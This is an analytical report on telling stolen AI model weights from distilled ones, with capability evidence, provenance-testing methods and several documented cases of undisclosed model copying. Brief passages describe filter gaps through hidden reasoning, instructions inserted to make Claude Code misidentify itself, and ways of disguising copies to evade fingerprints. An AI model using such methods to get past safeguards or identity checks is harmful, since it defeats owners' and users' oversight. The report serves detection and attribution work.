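Filters on the owner's servers block dangerous requests and answers. A distiller gets only the answers that the filters let through, whereas a thief gets the model without the filters. A stolen copy should therefore have skills, particularly in hacking, that a distilled model has had little chance to learn.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this argument to the assessment of K3 by the British and American government testers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' filters, which means that their results show what the models can do without that layer of protection:

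| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building attacks on known browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model managed to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in a simulated attack on a company | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Chance can't explain the middle row, where K3 failed all 41 tasks. If K3 had the best models' success rate and the tasks were independent, the probability of that result would be (21/41)^41, or less than one in 100 billion. Even a model with a 10% chance of success on each task would fail all of them only about 1% of the time. The tests were preliminary, and the comparison is with an average of several models, not with Fable 5 alone. Still, the result is strong evidence that K3 was not an unmodified copy of one of the best American models, unless something about the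 test setup severely impaired K3's performance.

It is much weaker evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, because K3 may just reason less well. Such an attack requires many correct steps in a row, so a small weakness at each step can greatly lower the success rate. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps in 54% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will do so in only 12%. K3 also trailed an older American model on very hard mathematics, and the filters on cyberattacks do not block mathematical answers.

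K3 showed some hacking ability, completing the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. It did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for this work in June. The Decoder notes that the British institute had previously estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, and that K3's results fit this pattern. An ordinary lag would therefore be enough to explain K3's results.

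A developer's priorities can leave the same gaps in a model's abilities as distillation does. CNAS gives the example of Chinese models that come close to American ones on a coding benchmark but lag on abstract puzzles. Coding may be easier to distil, or the developers may have spent their limited resources on skills that customers pay for. Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions against the companies but concedes that the gain from distillation is difficult to measure from outside.

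An easier approach would be to compare pairs of tasks that need similar amounts of reasoning, where the filters block only one task in each pair. One such pair might be finding a difficult bug in a program and building an attack from a similar bug. A distilled model should do much worse on the blocked task, whereas a model that reasons less well should do poorly on both. No one has published such a comparison for K3, so its cyber results could reflect either distillation or weaker reasoning.

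A model's capability profile is better at ruling out a straightforward copy than at proving theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of stolen copies of a leading model would show its full hacking ability, and that 20% of distilled models would reach the same level by other means. If the ability is present, the likelihood ratio is 95/20, or about 5, which raises a 2% probability of theft to about 9%. If it is missing, the ratio is 5/80, or 1/16, which lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

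The 20% may be too low. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 30 September 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Little more than two months earlier, its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had done worse than K3 in the tests. The US agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation. If they are right, a distiller can acquire a skill that the filters were meant to protect. Z.ai might have developed the skill itself with more training, or obtained it through a gap in the filters. Panfilov and colleagues found one such gap, where a model's hidden reasoning sometimes contained dangerous information even when its final answer was harmless.

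A lack of refusals is only weak evidence of distillation over theft. In the government tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An unmodified copy of the weights would keep the refusals its owner trained into it, so this behavior fits distillation slightly better than it fits an unmodified copy. But a thief could have removed the refusals, and an independent developer might never have trained them in.

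### Architecture and size

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count them and see how they are arranged in layers. Moonshot planned to publish K3's 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July.

A copy has the same number of layers, width and token vocabulary as the original. Further training changes the values of the weights but not their arrangement. A distilled model can differ from the original in all three, because the distiller trains a model of its own design on text from another model. If K3's dimensions differ from those of every model that Anthropic has trained, then K3 is not a plain copy of any of them, even if it sounds like Claude.

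Anthropic could make that comparison in minutes, but outsiders can't because the company does not publish its models' dimensions. They can only observe that the US agencies accused Moonshot of distillation in September, about two months after the planned publication date. If Anthropic had found a match, it would probably have led to a more serious accusation by then, although an owner might keep quiet about a theft during an investigation. Moonshot's plan to publish is also some evidence against a copy, because publishing stolen weights would let the owner check them directly.

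A match in architecture would not prove theft. Developers borrow one another's published designs, and Moonshot gave its earlier model Kimi K2 much the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. A match with an unpublished design would be more suspicious, but a rival could have stolen or guessed the design without taking the weights. The owner would then have to compare the two models' weights.

A mismatch in architecture does not rule out theft, because a thief can run the stolen model in private and distil it into a new model with a different architecture and dimensions. The owner's logs would then contain no distillation requests. The thief would also get better training data than an ordinary distiller, because a local copy gives the probability of every possible next token as well as the text of the answer. This costs far more than selling the stolen model directly, since the thief must still train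 a large model, but a company like Moonshot trains large models anyway.

The new model's capabilities might still expose such a thief. The stolen model would answer without the owner's filters, so the new model could learn the blocked skills as easily as any others. The owner might then find no suspicious requests in its logs, but see a rival model with a different architecture that is unexpectedly good at the tasks the filters block. K3's weak hacking results do not suggest this kind of theft, though a thief could also have left those skills out of the training data.

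### A model that gives the wrong name

When users ask a new chatbot what it is, it sometimes gives a competitor's name. This is weak evidence that its weights were stolen, because a model cannot look up where its weights came from. It predicts an answer from its training and any instructions that precede the conversation. A model trained on enough text in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude may do the same. Such text can come from distilled data or from ordinary web pages where people post their conversations with chatbots.

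A developer can also easily change the name a model gives itself, either by adding a line of hidden instructions or by briefly training the model to give the desired name. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its own software work and inserted instructions meant to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product.

A thief has a strong reason to correct the name before releasing anything, while an honest developer or a distiller may not notice that it is wrong. If, again with invented numbers, 10% of stolen copies and 30% of distilled models give the wrong name, the likelihood ratio for theft against distillation is 1/3, so seeing the wrong name makes theft less likely relative to distillation. It could still raise suspicion of both if models with no connection to the competitor almost never give that name.

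Style is harder to remove than a name. Panfilov and colleagues gave K3 a short fragment of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Fable 5, to continue. K3's reasoning and visible answers shifted towards Claude's style, and some of the answers were almost identical to Claude's. Models tend to continue in the style of whatever text they receive, so the size of the shift needs to be compared with the shift in models that have no link to Claude. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack that "there's no proof" but that the behaviour was consistent with distillation. The behaviour fits a plain copy less well, because a copy would use Claude's style without the fragment, and in the example that the researchers printed, K3 reasoned and wrote in a noticeably different style without it.

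## Can questioning a product show which weights it runs on?

The name a chatbot gives itself is easy to change, so provenance tests use behaviour that is harder to alter, such as a model's unusual mistakes or faint traces of the order of its training data. In published trials, the better tests identified about nine in ten altered copies and seldom matched unrelated models. The trials used fairly small models, and in nearly all of them nobody had tried to disguise the models.

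### The problem in formal terms

The owner has a model S and can examine it in full. The suspect product runs on an unknown model T, and investigators can only send it text and read its answers. They have to choose between two hypotheses:

- T derives from S, meaning that T is S itself or that someone made T by altering S's weights.
- T is independent of S, meaning that someone trained T without using S's weights.

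In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) set out the problem in much the same way. They count T as the same model whatever instructions or settings the product adds to it.

A test converts the answers into a score, A(S, T), and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, τ. Two rates describe how reliable it is:

true positive rate = P(A ≥ τ | T derives from S)

false positive rate = P(A ≥ τ | T is independent of S)

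The likelihood ratio of a match is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If a test catches 88% of copies and wrongly matches 1% of independent models, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 88. That would raise a 2% prior probability of copying to 64%, while a failure to match would lower it to about 0.25%.

Even certainty that T is S would not prove theft. If S is an open-weight model, the suspect may have downloaded it. If S is closed, the product may be passing its users' questions to the owner's servers through a reseller, in which case nobody has copied any weights. The owner can check for this by sending the product an unusual sentence and searching its own logs for that sentence, although requests that go through a cloud partner may not appear there.

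Investigators may also suspect that a product is a copy without knowing which model it copies. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the suspect with many candidates at once. If one candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest, the method lists it as a possible ancestor and tests the remaining candidates again, until none stands out. In a trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The candidates can include every open-weight model that the suspect might have used, so this is a good way to check the innocent explanation that the product was built on one of them. However, the method's mathematical guarantee limits only the chance of missing a true ancestor, not the chance of naming an unrelated model. The trial used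 models of at most 3 billion parameters.

### Tests that need the suspect's weights

Investigators who obtain the suspect's weights can compare them directly with the original weights. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) calculate a fingerprint from the matrices that control how much each earlier token affects the next one. The fingerprint doesn't change if someone rearranges the weights in certain ways that preserve the model's answers. They regard questioning a model as a way to raise suspicion, and think legal proof requires a neutral examiner with temporary access to both sets of weights.

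Tests that use the weights can also be wrong. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of seven unrelated models and found similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier method treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5, so it would not have recognised these as unrelated. In another comparison, one model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model than to its own chat version. Unrelated models probably have similar internal activity because their training data is similar. Tang and colleagues instead compare how the activity changes from layer to layer, and they report that this works even after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

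A company hiding a stolen model won't hand over its weights for such a comparison. The remaining tests need nothing from the suspect model except its answers or, in some cases, its token probabilities. They also require help from the original model's owner, because they start from that model or its training records.

### Shared mistakes

Scholars who study manuscripts look for shared errors, because two copies with the same odd mistake probably have a common source. Stemma applies this idea to multiple-choice questions:

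1. The owner's model answers 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam that covers many subjects. It answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a tendency to choose "B" has little effect.
2. The owner keeps the questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in most of the orders, while an unrelated model usually doesn't.
3. The owner ranks these questions by how strongly its model favours the wrong option and how rarely the unrelated model chooses it, and keeps the top 40.
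4. The suspect answers the 40 questions in all four orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the wrong options chosen by the owner's model.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "decision region" for the set of questions on which a model chooses a given option. Altering a model moves the boundaries of these regions a little, so the test uses questions that lie well inside them.

In one example, the source was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Its chat version chose the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10, the number expected from random guessing. The gap was much smaller on 40 randomly chosen questions (32 versus 21) because both models often answered correctly.

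The full trial used 56 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from seven lineages. Three of the lineages were Qwen models of similar design, which made the task harder. With a threshold allowing 1% false positives, Stemma recognised 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8%) and wrongly matched at most 6 of 672 unrelated ones. In a separate trial with different system instructions, added documents and sampling settings, it recognised 93.5%. The related models included fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for them.

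These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the same pairs on which they measured the true positive rate, whereas an investigator has to choose it in advance. Leading models may also make too few mistakes to compare. If a model gets 95% of 3,000 questions right, only 150 wrong answers remain, and other strong models would share some of those because the answer key itself is wrong. Harder questions should help, and Stemma did almost as well with a harder version of the exam.

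### Optimised prompts

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses near-ties between words. A model asked for a random word might be far more likely to answer "dog" than "cat", but adding the right string of odd characters to the request can make the two almost equally likely. An unrelated model given the same string need not share the slight preference that remains. One such preference could easily match by chance, but a few hundred together serve as a fingerprint.

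To build it, the owner chooses 300 pairs of words from the same category, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, a program repeatedly changes a string of 20 tokens to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + 0.5 |z₁ − z₂| + penalty

Here z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for the two words, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the first word's score rises relative to the second's, and the second term rises as the gap widens, so the search ends near a tie. The penalty applies when other words are together more likely than the first word, since the suspect would then seldom output either word of the pair.

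Investigators send each of the 300 prompts to the suspect 100 times, or 30,000 requests in all, and note which word of the pair appears more often. The score is the share of pairs on which the suspect and the owner's model favour the same word. Hu and colleagues set the threshold by measuring the scores of 13 unrelated models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to their average.

They tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised versions of five models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the original model, the method recognised 87–96% of the fine-tuned versions and 81–98% of the quantised ones, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. It also recognised 64 of 70 merged models. On two larger models, of 14 and 20 billion parameters, it recognised about 90% of the altered versions with no false positives. The versions it missed had often lost much of their ability. For example,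 the missed versions of one Mistral model had lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU.

When Zhang and colleagues ran this method on their own models, it recognised only 7% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. To save computing, they used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 search steps instead of 1,000. The shorter search is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rate, because Hu and colleagues still caught 91% of the fine-tuned versions of one model with 200 steps. Chat formatting doesn't explain it either, because removing the formatting raised the rate only to 8%. The smaller number of word pairs, the stricter threshold and the greater similarity among unrelated models may all have contributed. An independent run of the full method would settle the question. Until then, the high rates are best treated as what the method achieves under its designers' conditions.

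### Memory of late training

A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.)

The owner takes a sample of passages from its training data and looks up when the model saw each one. Investigators then measure how probable each passage is according to the suspect. Some passages are simply easier to predict than others, so they subtract the result for an unrelated reference model, and calculate:

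φ = ρ(log p_T(xᵢ) − log p_R(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its position in the training order, and p_T and p_R are the probabilities from the suspect model and the reference model. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if later passages always rank higher and is close to 0 if the order makes no difference. A copy should have a φ above zero.

The false positive rate is provable because developers normally shuffle their training data at random. If the suspect has no connection to the owner's training run, its probabilities cannot depend on how the shuffle came out, so the true order is one of many that were equally likely. Investigators can compare φ for the true order with φ for random reorderings, and the p-value is the share of reorderings that score at least as well. In practice, a standard formula gives the same answer without any reshuffling. An owner who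 declares a match only when the p-value is below 1% will wrongly match 1% of independent models, even those trained on exactly the same text.

Stemma and the optimised prompts have no such guarantee. Their false positive rates come from samples of unrelated models, and a new model might resemble the owner's more closely than any of those did. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an example with an earlier test, which counts how often two models predict the same next token. Two models trained separately on nearly the same data agreed 80% of the time, but one of them agreed only 77% with its own fine-tuned version, so the test would have called the two separately trained models related. This matters for leading developers, whose training data probably overlaps a great deal.

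The price of the guarantee is the amount of text. The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and its standard error is about 1/√n for n passages. For a correlation of 0.01:

- With 10,000 passages, the standard error is 0.01, so the result could easily be chance.
- With 100,000 passages, the correlation is 3.2 standard errors above zero, which chance would produce about once in 1,300 tries.
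- With a million passages, it is 10 standard errors above zero, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose training order is public. According to their appendix, they used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens (6.4 million tokens) for Pythia and between 1 million and 5 million passages for OLMo, though their main text gives smaller totals. They estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, and that this many tokens would have cost $179 at the 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model.

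The published p-values cover 41 versions of these models. At a threshold of 0.01, the test identifies 38 of them (93%). The three it misses are all small models that had become much worse than the originals at predicting ordinary text. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. The test also revealed that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data from the one listed in its documentation.

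A commercial product is harder to test because it may return only text. Investigators then have to send the start of each passage and check whether the product continues it correctly. With 3 million passages and one attempt at each, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.00016. But 3 million requests is nearly as many as the 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, so the product's operator might well notice and block them. A chatbot may also comment on a fragment instead of continuing it. In the Stemma trial, the test that counts matching next tokens identified 82% of related pairs when every model received plain text, but only 19% when most received chat formatting.

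The published rates for the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Models tested | True positives | False positives | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | 56 models, 1.7–14 billion parameters | 88% | 1% | No separate rate | No separate rate | No separate rate |
| Optimised prompts (Hu and colleagues) | 693 versions of five models, up to 8 billion parameters | 81–98% | 0–1.5% | 87–96% | 81–98% | 91% |
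| Memory of late training (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | 41 versions of Pythia and OLMo, 1–12 billion parameters | 93% | 1%, by proof | 93%, for nearly the same set | Not tested | No separate rate |

A false positive rate of 1% is low for a single suspect but not for a search of the whole market. If investigators test 100 unrelated products, they should expect one false match. It would make sense to screen products with Stemma, which needs only 160 answers plus a short calibration, and then run the more demanding training-order test on any that match. That test can use a threshold far stricter than 1%, because most of the genuine copies had p-values below one in 100 million.

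### Canaries and implanted fingerprints

An owner can also plant a fingerprint. The simplest kind is a canary, a secret phrase that triggers a specific response. If that response is a random string of 40 zeros and ones, an unrelated model has less than one chance in a trillion of guessing it, so a single question could provide stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary ones.

The owner must train the canary into the model before the theft, because the stolen copy won't include anything the owner's model learns later. An owner can still build the three tests above after discovering a theft, as long as it has kept the original weights and, for the training-order test, a record of the training order.

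A canary must also survive further training. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested two older kinds of implanted fingerprint in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds make the model give a fixed reply to a trigger, and 90–100% of the triggers worked at first. After ordinary fine-tuning on each of three public datasets, one kind failed completely in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the other in six.

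Xu and colleagues propose planting ordinary text instead. They train the model on 100 news items and later check whether the suspect model gives each item an unusually high probability compared with slightly reworded versions. A reference model, trained on similar items, corrects for text that any model would give a high probability. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of items the model wasn't trained on would exceed it.

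In unmodified models, 97–100% of the planted items passed. After fine-tuning, the share of items that passed ranged from 15% to 98%. Even 15% would be unlikely by chance if the expected rate were 5%: the probability of 15 or more items in 100 passing would be about one in 7,000, assuming that the items are independent. The fingerprint also survived merging when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mixture. The main experiments did not cover quantisation. The method needs token probabilities, which many products do not provide.

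Canaries are hard to use as public evidence, because an owner who reveals one can no longer rely on it to catch other copies, while keeping it secret requires the public to trust the owner's word. The same is true of fingerprints made from chosen questions. Zhang, Xu and Zheng warn that a dishonest accuser could search for prompts on which an independent model happens to give the "right" answers. To guard against this, the owner could deposit the canary or the questions with a neutral party before anyone examines the suspect model. The training-order test is easier for outsiders to check, because the owner can publish the order of just part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let others repeat the calculation.

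### Do distilled models cause false matches?

Distilled models could cause false matches, but the three studies of black-box tests do not measure how often. Zhang and colleagues tested distilled models, each made by training an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers. They counted a match with the open-weight model as correct and did not test for matches with the stronger models. Their results show that a distilled model can still match the open-weight model it was built from, but not whether it also matches the stronger model, which is the question that matters for a case like Kimi K3 and Claude.

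Stemma seems the most exposed to this problem, since a model that learns from millions of another model's answers may also learn some of its mistakes. Suppose that 30% of distilled models reached Stemma's threshold (an invented figure). A match would then favour copying over distillation by only 88 to 30, or about three to one. The optimised prompts should be less exposed, because their strings are unlike anything in a distiller's training data.

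The proof behind the training-order test does not apply to distilled models. It covers only models that are independent of the owner's training run, and a distilled model learns from answers that depend on that run. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that a model's own writing contains a faint trace of its training order. A model distilled from billions of tokens of such writing might pick up the trace, though its trace would probably be weaker than a copy's.

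A secret canary best distinguishes stolen weights from distillation, because distillers would capture the canary's reply in their data only if they happened to send the secret phrase. For the other tests, an owner could distil its model into a smaller one of a different design, run each test on the result, and set the threshold above the distilled model's score.

### Suspects who disguise the model

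Stemma's published rates are for suspect models that nobody has altered to avoid detection. Hu and colleagues tested such alteration and found that their fingerprint nearly always survived when the person altering the model knew only the general method, but not when that person knew the fingerprint itself. Owners therefore have good reason to guard their fingerprints as carefully as their weights and to store the two separately, since an intruder who reaches the weights may also reach any fingerprints kept with them.

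Disguising a copy makes it harder to catch, but doesn't make an unrelated model more likely to match. A match would therefore still be fairly strong evidence of theft, while a failure to match would be much weaker evidence against it. For example, if disguise cut the true positive rate from 88% to 30% and left the false positive rate at 1%, a match would still raise a 2% probability of theft to 38%, but a failure to match would lower it only to 1.4%.

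Disguising a model may also make it less capable. Many of the copies missed by the optimised prompts and the training-order test had lost much of their ability, although this was a side effect of ordinary training, not of an attempt to hide. A state with skilled engineers might be able to disguise a model with less damage.

### The need for a product to question

These tests are fast once a suspect product is available. On a single chip, Stemma takes about five minutes to build its questions and less than a minute to check a small suspect model. The optimised prompts take about 60 hours of computing to build, but the owner can do this in advance. Checking a suspect model with them takes 28 minutes. An owner could have a first result on the day a suspicious product appears.

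A product that runs on stolen weights may not appear for a year, or ever. Outsiders can seldom question a model that a thief uses only for research or cyberattacks. The thief may instead sell a new model distilled in private from the stolen one. Investigators can question that model freely, but its weights do not derive from the owner's, so a test that correctly tells copies from distilled models will show no match.

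## How have undisclosed copies of models been exposed?

In several cases, outsiders have accused a developer of releasing a model built on someone else's without saying so. Four of these cases are documented well enough to compare: Cursor's Composer 2, the leaked model Miqu, Llama3-V and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. The accusers mostly relied on cruder evidence than the provenance tests researchers have designed, and they usually found it within a week of release. Only Miqu came from weights the owner had not published. The other three cases concern undisclosed use of open-weight models, but investigators can detect this in much the same way as use of stolen weights.

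### Composer 2: a name in the service

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI models, released its own coding model, Composer 2. Its launch post did not mention that the model was built on another company's. A developer called Fynn then noticed an internal identifier in the service's responses. According to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, the identifier included the name of Cursor's parent company, "rl" for reinforcement learning (a form of further training), and "kimi-k2p5". The last part referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

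Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, tested the tokenizer of Cursor's Composer 2 and found it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". A tokenizer is the list of text pieces that a model reads, and outsiders can often compare tokenizers without seeing any files because many services report how many tokens each request used. Du called Composer 2 "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model" and publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees.

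Cursor confirmed that Du was right about the model's origin, and a vice president, Lee Robinson, added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported on 23 March. But Moonshot's official account said Cursor had permission to use Kimi through a commercial partnership that Fireworks AI had arranged, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, is openly based on the same model.

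A senior employee of the model's developer correctly identified the copy but misjudged whether the copying was legitimate. An owner that finds a match should check its contracts and resellers before alleging theft.

An identifier like Cursor's is better evidence than the name a chatbot gives itself, because engineers wrote it to keep track of their models. But anyone can rename a file in a minute, so investigators can learn almost nothing from the absence of a suspicious name.

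### Miqu: a model too good for its uploader

According to *Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024), a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. An anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan the same day. In the first tests, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

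Users tried to infer the model's origin from its prompt format, the arrangement of markers around a user's request. That is weak evidence, since anyone can train a model to use a published format. The model's size and quality were better evidence, because an anonymous individual was very unlikely to have trained such a model alone. The weights had therefore probably come from one of a few companies. A similar model from a large company would have aroused much less suspicion.

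Some people guessed that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt. On 31 January its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders had named the right developer, but only Mistral could explain how the weights had leaked. An owner that gives each customer a copy with a different watermark can also tell whose copy has leaked.

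### Llama3-V: knowledge that nobody had published

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a University of Southern California graduate announced Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. They claimed it cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

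In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 compared Llama3-V with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The two models had the same structure and configuration file except for variable names. Their tokenizers also matched, including special tokens that the Chinese developers had only just introduced. When pzc163 asked about the match, the Llama3-V team replied that it had taken the tokenizer from an older MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer file was a different size. The team then deleted the question and hid the model's page.

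A shared tokenizer shows only that someone had the tokenizer file, which anyone can copy without using the weights, so the false explanation was more incriminating than the matching tokenizer.

The Chinese developers investigated and posted their results in the same discussion. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's code once someone changed the parameter names. More importantly, Llama3-V could read Tsinghua bamboo characters, an ancient script from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). The developers had spent months scanning and labelling these characters and not released the data, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

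They tested several models on 1,000 images of the characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer on 87% of them, while no other pair of models agreed on any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 images in common. These figures also show how often the two models made exactly the same mistake:

- Images that at least one model misread: 236 + 194 − 182 = 248
- Images that both read correctly: 1,000 − 248 = 752
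- Identical wrong answers: 870 − 752 = 118

The two models gave the same wrong answer on about 118 of the 182 images that both misread, or 65%. Models that had learned the script separately might both misread a damaged character, but they would rarely choose the same wrong character this often.

Distillation could in principle pass on such mistakes, but the distiller would have needed to show MiniCPM many images of the characters, and the labelled collection was private. The developers also found that adding random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model with nearly the same results as Llama3-V. Someone may have added noise to disguise the copy, though the discussion does not establish this.

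The developers had trained the model on the bamboo characters as an experimental feature. Anyone who copied the weights also copied this feature, probably without knowing it was there, so it served as an accidental canary.

ModelBest confirmed the similarities on 2 June. Two of the authors admitted the same day that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They apologised the next day for failing to credit the Chinese researchers and took down their references to the model.

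### Pangu Pro MoE: a disputed match

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. In this type of model, only some parts work on each token. On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's case that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, meaning that it had turned an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and then trained it further.

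The test looks at four matrices in each layer, all from the part of the model that controls how tokens affect one another. It measures the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each matrix and tracks it from the first layer to the last. This gives four curves per model, which the test compares with the matching curves of another model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

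Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab also said it had properly licensed and marked all the open-source components. Reuse of open-source code could explain another piece of evidence, a notice that zhangxinyue (2025) reported in Pangu's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", because developers often reuse published code without using the weights that came with it. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

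The correlation of 0.927 turned out to be much less unusual than it looked. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied the same statistic to 27 pairs of models from different developers, and at least five pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen:

| Unrelated pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.952 |
| Yi 6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 |
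| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.928 |

A likely reason is that each curve has only a few dozen points and changes fairly smoothly with depth. If the spread rises towards the last layers in two models, their curves will correlate strongly even if the models have nothing else in common.

If about one unrelated pair in five scores this high, the likelihood ratio is at most about 5. That would raise a 20% suspicion to at most about 56%, which is far from proof. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used models of about 6 to 8 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues expect their method to work better on larger ones. But the original accusation included too few unrelated models to show how often such models score this high.

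A stronger test came the following month. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token:

1. Zhang found 101,486 tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies. (Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but about two-thirds of its tokens are the same.)
2. A program calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's.
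3. It then measured how close this rotation is to a simple reordering of the positions in each list. In a copy, each position should still correspond to one position in the original, even if someone has shuffled them.

In unrelated models the rotation should be random, and the probability of a score of at least c is then roughly

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n is the number of positions. The factor n! allows for the program having chosen the best of all possible reorderings. Qwen2.5-14B has about 5,000 positions, so an exact copy would score about 5,000, while chance could produce a few hundred at most. Pangu scored 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^(−3,000,000).

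Zhang warns that rounding errors could change that exponent a great deal, so readers shouldn't take it literally. The test's results on models with a known history matter more. It showed no match between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, despite their similar architectures. Zhang also trained four small models, using two datasets and two sets of random starting weights. Models matched when they shared starting weights, even if they were trained on different data, but not when they shared only the training data.

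Similar training data is therefore a poor explanation for the match between Pangu and Qwen. Identical starting weights could also produce a match, but two companies training models of different designs are very unlikely to have started with the same random numbers. The test does not show which model came first, but Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pangu appeared. Huawei probably built Pangu on Qwen's weights, and Zhang's result is much stronger evidence of this than the correlation of 0.927. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, since both models are public and it takes less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

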